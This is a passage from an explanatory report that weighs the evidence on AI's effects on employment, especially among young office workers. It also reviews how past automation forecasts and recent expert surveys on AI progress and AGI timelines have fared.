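Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its AI model, Claude, to do. Anthropic classifies each use as automating a task or helping a person with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where automating uses were common, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly used Claude as a helper. This is the best clue that AI itself is involved, although the data cover only one company's product.

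Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. The payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

### What else could have opened it

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Many firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes two studies that found that AI-exposed jobs were in trouble before ChatGPT was released. One dates the fall in job advertisements to 2022 and suggests that interest rates are a better explanation than AI.

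Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival causes by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Occupations compared after allowing for | Most exposed group's shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
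| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the test may miss what expensive borrowing did to software firms. Its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Still, the gap kept widening after rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

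Pandemic hiring explains part of the longer history. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, but a return to normal doesn't explain the roughly 17 points lost since.

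Education is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, because controlling for it halves the estimated effect of AI. School closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, and employers may have lost interest in graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But graduates also do the kind of work language models do best, which relies on written and teachable knowledge, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect. Among occupations where few workers have degrees, employment also fell in those most exposed to AI, which problems specific to graduates cannot explain.

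The other serious doubt is whether ADP's customers resemble the rest of the country. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024 it shows a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed groups, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points, but disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the Census survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Revisions to the survey's population estimates may account for some of that.

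AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in American corporate offices, but by an uncertain amount, and the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. They add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring, like the original 13%, have become more sensitive to technical choices.

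Findings also depend on how researchers rank occupations. Clerical jobs rank high on exposure, because AI could do much of the work, but low on usage, because few clerks use it yet. The ADP result holds under five other exposure measures. But one study that Brookings cites, which used a national household survey, found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. That survey is too small to track narrow age groups within occupations, so the study could easily miss a problem confined to beginners.

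### Danish firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

An exposure score shows what AI could do in an occupation, but not whether a particular employer uses it. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about their use of AI for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The survey covered eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

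Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. They found no gain in pay even among people who said that chatbots saved them over an hour a day. Chatbot users did earn more, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use, but they had earned more before chatbots existed, and the estimates allow for this.

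Young workers' share of employment had fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark, much as in the United States. If AI were the cause, the losses should be concentrated at firms that use it, but they were not. The early-career share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. They could therefore account for at most 0.14 points of the overall decline, less than a quarter of it.

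This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for young people's difficulties, but it has two weaknesses. The records end in December 2024, before firms had agents that could carry out long pieces of work, and the American gap has widened since then. The study also detects only differences between adopters and non-adopters. If managers everywhere stopped hiring graduates because they expected AI to do the work soon, both groups would shrink together and the study would find no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause.

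ADP's records do not identify firms, so the Stanford economists could not repeat the Danish test and compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least where people use Claude little. This suggests that AI contributed to the decline, though heavy-use states may differ in other ways, such as how much earlier technology hiring their employers had to reverse.

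The Danish survey also found early signs of reinstatement. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting AI tools into the office's routines. Most users spent the time they saved on other work. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did had their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes, but they were too few to raise average earnings.

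### The totals, and the jobs that never appeared

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the *occupational mix* of the whole American workforce, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing clerks and programmers in large numbers, their shares would fall quickly. The Lab's researchers found that the mix stayed stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. In early 2026 they called anxiety about AI's effect on jobs "largely speculative" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Their analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

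The mix of occupations has changed at about the pace it did after the commercial arrival of computers in 1984 and the internet in 1996, which rules out a sudden upheaval. But a fall in hiring of beginners would barely change the mix for several years, because most people in an occupation are not beginners. The Yale and Stanford findings are therefore compatible.

The effect would look larger if it included jobs that employers might have created but didn't. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a workforce-training non-profit, estimated that number in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026). If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. The actual number is 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar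 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued, which it might not have after a pandemic, a hiring boom and a sharp rise in interest rates. The researchers name interest rates and the end of the hiring boom as possible causes. Like the Stanford team, they find that the shortfall came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the whole economy it was almost unchanged.

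RAISE US has a stake in how AI affects jobs. It began with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). That is a reason to trust the count more than the projection, but not to reject the organization's figures.

Two studies of new graduates published in September 2026 appear to contradict each other. A US Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because they went into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates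 or young people without degrees, even when they count graduates who wanted a job but were not looking.

The results differ mostly because the studies measure different things. Fairlie and Wu follow all recent graduates, so a bad year for computer science students can be hard to see in figures that also include nurses and teachers. Unemployment figures also count a programmer who takes a job in a shop as employed. The Census result fits the history of the telephone operators, whose losses partly took the form of worse jobs.

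The evidence on pay is less settled. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, report in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, with no change in employment. The Stanford economists found roughly the reverse. Apollo's largest effect was among service workers and its smallest among top earners, which is odd for a technology used mostly in offices. The end of unusually large post-pandemic raises for low-paid workers may partly explain this pattern.

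Companies' own announcements are weaker evidence than any of these studies. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather blame AI for layoffs than admit to hiring too many people. Amazon, unusually, blamed bureaucracy, not AI, for its cuts.

### Beyond office work

The measured job losses are concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as programming, customer service and clerical jobs, and are mostly among beginners. Manual work, cleaning and personal care are mostly in the groups least exposed to AI. In the ADP sample, employment in the three least exposed groups grew by 5 to 16% in every age group from late 2022 to June 2026. The American economy added jobs outside white-collar work throughout this period.

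These figures can't show whether robots are displacing workers. The exposure scores rate what a language model can do with text, so a warehouse robot would not raise a warehouse worker's score. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they are few compared with the country's human drivers, and a local loss of driving jobs would be too small to see in a national total. None of the studies described here looks separately at drivers, factory workers or warehouse staff.

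For physical work there are mainly projections. In *Workforce in motion*, McKinsey's Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast firms automate. They expect declines mainly in office support, retail, and transport and logistics, and growth in health care, construction and management. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation removes. These projections depend on assumptions about adoption, so they cannot confirm that AI is changing every sector.

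When Brookings reviewed the evidence in 2026, fewer than one American firm in five used AI in any capacity, and fewer still used it directly to produce goods or services. Present data support claims of transformation only for parts of office work, though AI may still transform work in all sectors.

### How much calm totals can show

Stable total employment is good evidence that mass job loss has not begun. About 160 million Americans have jobs. If AI had put even 5% of them out of work, that would be eight million people, and other trends could not plausibly have hidden a loss that large.

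The totals are much weaker evidence about the effects of AI systems that don't exist yet or that few firms have adopted. Pay and jobs can hold steady until a machine costs less than the worker, as in the wage-ceiling example, and electric motors took decades to raise productivity. People who expect gradual change would have predicted roughly the 2026 figures, and so would most of those who expect a later upheaval.

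Today's calm labour-market totals should only slightly lower estimates of the chance of very rapid AI progress. Suppose someone starts with the 14% probability that economists gave to such progress, and thinks totals this calm had a 95% chance of appearing if progress was going to be slower and a 70% chance if it was going to be very rapid. Their estimate should then fall from 14% to about 11%. The 95% and 70% figures are invented, but only someone who thought rapid progress would already have caused mass unemployment should lower the estimate by much more.

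This is why both sides can cite the same data. In 2025 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that the first ADP result had changed his mind yet again about whether AI was reducing work for young Americans. People who expect slow change point instead to growing total employment, the stable mix of occupations and the precisely estimated zero effects in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard think a good deal of reorganisation lies behind those zeros, and they compare the situation with the early years of computers. On that view, the data fit the early stage of a large change, though a small change would produce similar figures.

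Even the larger estimates of jobs lost to AI so far are small compared with the losses in the scenarios. If AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, that would be about 1% of American employment. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought very rapid AI progress might eliminate around 10 million jobs by 2050, and we cannot tell from current figures whether the country is heading for losses on that scale.

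### What would separate the two views

The most informative thing to watch is the age of the workers affected. If AI replaces only the work beginners do, the gap should stay among young workers, and it may narrow as employers create new entry-level work. Experienced workers in the same occupations have not fallen behind so far, but they should start to if AI is becoming able to do the whole job.

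A shift from fewer hires to more layoffs would also suggest that AI is replacing workers. Employers can stop hiring on a guess about the future, but they seldom dismiss trained staff unless something else can do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed graduates in California, which would matter if other states showed the same pattern.

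The business cycle will provide another test, because a general hiring slowdown hurts people seeking a first job most, with or without AI. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, the labour economist Berger (2026) saw growing evidence that the American job market was regaining momentum. If hiring recovers and young people in exposed occupations still do not get jobs, a general slump can't be the explanation. If the gap closes, AI was probably a smaller cause than the Stanford figures suggest.

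The most direct test would be to repeat the Danish comparison with data from 2026 or later, now that many firms use agents. If adopters hired fewer beginners than similar non-adopters, that would be strong evidence against the gradual view, especially if their total employment also fell. The test would still miss firms that cut hiring in anticipation of AI.

The unemployment rate is probably the least useful place to look for AI's effect on jobs. It also moves with storms, seasons and recessions, and Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that statisticians can hardly separate a slow, scattered effect of AI from these. Monthly records of everyone's age, occupation and employer would be much more useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe such data as ideal, but the United States does not have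 them.

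## Predictions: how earlier ones turned out, and what forecasters say now

Current labour-market figures fit both gradual change and the early stage of an upheaval, so people who expect either one rely heavily on forecasts. Some past forecasters predicted that machines would soon leave workers with little to do, and were wrong or far too early. Others, mostly in the past few years, underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

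### Alarms about work

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher, and that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough. He also popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", meaning job losses that occur when employers find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected this to be temporary.

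Keynes's income forecast has come true ahead of its 2030 deadline. Output per person is roughly seven times its 1930 level in the United States and more than four times in Britain. But he overestimated how much of the gain people would take as free time. The full-time week has shortened only from about 48 hours to about 40, although people also spend more years in education and retirement.

In March 1964 a committee of academics and activists, among them the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One revolution was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee expected it to bring almost unlimited output with "progressively less human labor", so jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income. They asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate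 income. They set no date, but wrote as if the change had already begun. American unemployment then fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. About 69 million Americans had jobs in 1964, compared with about 160 million now.

Congress responded to such fears by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Robert Solow, the head of IBM and several union leaders. In February 1966 the commission concluded that technology eliminates "jobs, not work". Output per hour had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% in the decades before, but this was far from explosive growth. The commission blamed recent high unemployment mainly on weak demand, which the government could raise. Unemployment fell as demand grew, though Vietnam War spending and the military draft helped. The commission rejected the alarm but still wanted precautions,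 including public jobs for half a million people who could not find work.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, is the source of the most quoted number. It put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge by hand whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments to find which features, such as dexterity, originality or persuasion, made a job hard to automate, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70%.

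Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might become able to do. They did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, though many readers thought they had. The United States has added more than 20 million jobs since their estimate. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of whole occupations, and estimated that 9% of jobs in rich countries could be automated.

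The ranking of occupations has also held up poorly. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94% chance of automation, and software developers and writers about 4%. The United States now has more accountants than it did in 2013, while programming and writing are among the tasks language models do best. Their forecast runs to about 2033, so their claim about what machines can do may still come true, but for different jobs.

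Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel prize, told a Toronto conference in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI now matches specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, discuss the results with other doctors and treat patients.

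These forecasts failed for different reasons, and only some of those reasons would still protect workers from more capable AI. Radiologists kept their jobs because AI could do only one of their tasks, and they would lose that protection if it learned the rest. *The Triple Revolution* overestimated what computers could do, as did AI researchers. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The reason Keynes was wrong would protect workers for longer. People with higher incomes wanted more goods and services, and making them would keep creating work as long as people could do some of it better or more cheaply than machines.

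The record of past predictions is good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date for mass unemployment. But it cannot show that all such predictions will fail, because nobody has collected a representative sample of them. People remember the famous ones partly because they were wrong, as Leontief's comparison of workers with horses has been so far.

### Predictions that AI would move more slowly

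In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict events in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions to reach their deadlines. The largest errors were about AI. The table gives the probability that participants had assigned to what actually happened:

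| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually did. The typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, which suggests that careful thought about AI added little accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

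The tournament was also meant to bring the two groups closer together, but it failed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists worried more than superforecasters about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The scores have not settled the disagreement, because participants who predicted the near future well did not tend toward either side's view of the distant future.

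People who already expected rapid progress did better at predicting 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for that year. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on two of five tests and fairly close on two others. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. The median forecast for cybersecurity was about 20 points too low.

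The forecasters were much less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so we can learn little from one year's accuracy about who is right about 2035.

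*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with results up to October 2026. In early 2025, Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He then predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July.

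The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, an AI system seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations that describe fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

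Todd attributes his errors partly to a habit of averaging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he predicted a rate between the old and new ones. He also saw a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate steady percentage growth, probably makes the same mistake common among people who have never looked at the data.

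AI company leaders erred the other way, but Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which follows 11 loud public predictions, is much harsher. Of the five that had reached their deadlines by September 2026, it counts only the olympiad gold medal as correct. The four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two assessments are compatible, since a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss but may be close enough for planning. The 11 predictions are also a poor sample because they were chosen for being loud.

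AI capabilities have advanced faster than forecast, but nearly all of these forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now.

### How accurate are forecasts over decades?

Most of the relevant forecasts concern 2040 or 2050, and few studies have scored predictions that far ahead. In 2019, Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts to evaluate and found that most old ones were too vague to mark right or wrong, and that few gave probabilities.

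The technology forecasts that have been checked have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked a panel to judge the list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half had happened by 2000, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts of military technology made in the 1990s for about 2020. They found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were far more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as new weapons. If that pattern holds for AI, predictions about office work should be more reliable than predictions about robots.

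Shannon Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods in a 2013 study of many technology forecasts. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than distant ones, and extrapolating from numerical data worked better than asking for opinions. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but trend data gave better predictions of when. Forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. So if AI experts expect a breakthrough in 2047, their prediction of the event deserves more weight than their prediction of the year.

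Economic and political outcomes are harder to predict than inventions because they depend on what people decide to do. In a two-decade study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts a few years ahead were hardly better than chance. Tetlock also co-wrote the most detailed survey of AI's economic effects, in which people forecast 25 years ahead.

### What economists expected in early 2026

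That survey, in which economists gave very rapid AI progress a 14% chance, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago led it with the Forecasting Research Institute. The final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on it.

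Each person first predicted growth, employment and other outcomes while taking everything into account. They then made a *conditional forecast* for each of three scenarios, that is, a prediction of what would happen if that scenario came true. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload dishwashers in some homes.
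- **Moderate.** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

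An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people can today. The scenarios don't specify how widely or quickly AI is adopted, so a respondent could expect rapid progress and still think regulators or slow-moving firms will delay its effects.

Economists gave 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 12.6% and the public at 18.1%. The median forecasts for 2050 were:

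| Group | Annual growth, all things considered | Annual growth, rapid scenario | Participation, all things considered | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth is optimistic, even though it is close to the average of the past five years. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts for the late 2020s that Karger's team collected lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. An ageing population should slow growth, so the economists evidently expected AI to offset some of the slowdown. They predicted that by 2030 productivity growth would have risen about half as much as computers raised it in the late 1990s.

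In the rapid scenario, one extra percentage point of annual growth would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be. Growth of 3.5% would be lower than the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, a share last seen in the late 1930s, up from 71% in 2023. Labour's share of income would fall from 55% to 45%. Median household income would still rise, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000.

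The estimate of ten million lost jobs comes from comparing two scenarios. Economists expected a labor force participation rate of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. With about 270 million American adults, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the team rounded down. The economists expected unemployment to reach only 6%, so most of these people would have stopped looking for work.

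There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. When the team combined all the economists' ranges for the rapid scenario, they found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, which has no precedent in modern American history. The survey therefore gives some support to both sides, since the typical economist expected even very capable AI to bring changes of a familiar size, but the group as a whole did not rule out an upheaval.

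Economists expected modest growth mainly because electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, ageing and lower immigration. Most economists (72%) supported retraining as a remedy, but only 14% favoured a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The survey makes it possible to test this. Karger's team measured the total spread of economists' forecasts and divided it into four parts:

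| Source of the spread | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

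Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement, and the second is at least fifty times larger than the fourth. Economists who agree about how capable AI will be still disagree about how quickly firms will adopt it and how many new jobs will replace the old ones. The largest part of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own answers, which was high for most of them.

The calculation depends on how little the economists' growth forecasts differed between scenarios. They expected growth by 2030 of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. If two economists accept those figures, but one gives the scenarios chances of 50%, 45% and 5% and the other 20%, 50% and 30%, their overall growth forecasts are 2.3% and 2.7%, even though they disagree sharply about AI. By comparison, the middle half of economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario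 alone ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

Somebody who thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth would get a very different result, because raising the chance of the rapid scenario by ten points would then add nearly three points to expected growth. The finding is therefore good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with AI developers, who may differ from them on both the likelihood of rapid progress and its effect on growth.

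Karger's team acknowledges a related weakness. The rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI capabilities, so one respondent may have imagined AI that barely qualifies and another AI far beyond that. Any resulting difference in their forecasts would appear in the survey as disagreement about economics.

### The expert panel and its dates for AGI

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about once a month over three years. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the panel can track how their views change.

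The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views on AGI and on AI's overall importance, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Respondents placed AI on the writer Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8, the technology of a century, includes electricity; level 9, the technology of a millennium, includes agriculture; and level 10, the highest, is for events like the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

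Experts considered a change on the scale of electricity and a larger one equally likely by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025, when superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards. By spring 2026, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the century".

LEAP defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

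The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance by the late 2050s, though these estimates are rough because the medians may come from different people. The same method gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35% that experts gave to a change larger than electricity by 2040. Some experts may think AI can transform society without being general, and a few very high answers may have raised the average. Some may not have checked whether their two answers were consistent.

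Another survey, from June and July 2026, asked about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% now. The experts saw a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more. They expected little extra growth in developing countries, partly because AI might remove the factory jobs through which poor countries have traditionally grown richer. The previous survey, covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy.

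### Problems with the questions

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for when machines could take over all occupations was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. That gap is longer than the time from now until either side's usual date for AGI.

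LEAP has also had a problem with wording. An early question asked panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, which is a different quantity. Someone who was sure that a quarter of the panel would always call progress rapid would answer 25%, even if they thought the rapid scenario had no chance of happening. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

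The scenarios contain disputed assumptions. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a forecasting website where the expected date for a comparable household robot was mid-2032. Respondents who doubted that the robots would arrive by 2030 had no slower scenario to choose, so the survey may make experts look more confident of progress than they are.

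Summaries can add another layer of error. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound more confident about AI forecasting than the full report did. The company has an interest in AI not replacing its forecasters, but anyone can check its complaint against the report.

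### Who answers, and what they gain

Karger's team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two belonged to the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers for experience and region changed the main results little, but it cannot correct for any tendency of people interested in the subject to reply more often.

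The team paid economists $100 an hour, with additional prizes for the best written explanations. It did not pay for accuracy, which would have been impossible for the 2050 forecasts. The team showed past data prominently beside each question and suspects this may have pulled answers toward historical trends. That would help explain why so many forecasts were close to the recent average.

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that AGI would arrive within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also suggested that year that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while economists expected 6% in 2030 even if progress was rapid. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts company leaders' dates of 2026 to 2029 for human-level AI with the later dates of LEAP's experts, and quotes *The Economist*'s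 suspicion that some grand claims come "with at least one eye on marketing".

Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon helps a company raise money and recruit staff, so suspicion of its leaders' forecasts is reasonable. But the leaders also see unreleased systems, and they have recently predicted AI's abilities better than most outsiders. Their forecasts deserve more weight on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two than on employment, where they have no special knowledge and nothing close to Amodei's figure has appeared yet.

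### Forecasts overtaken within months

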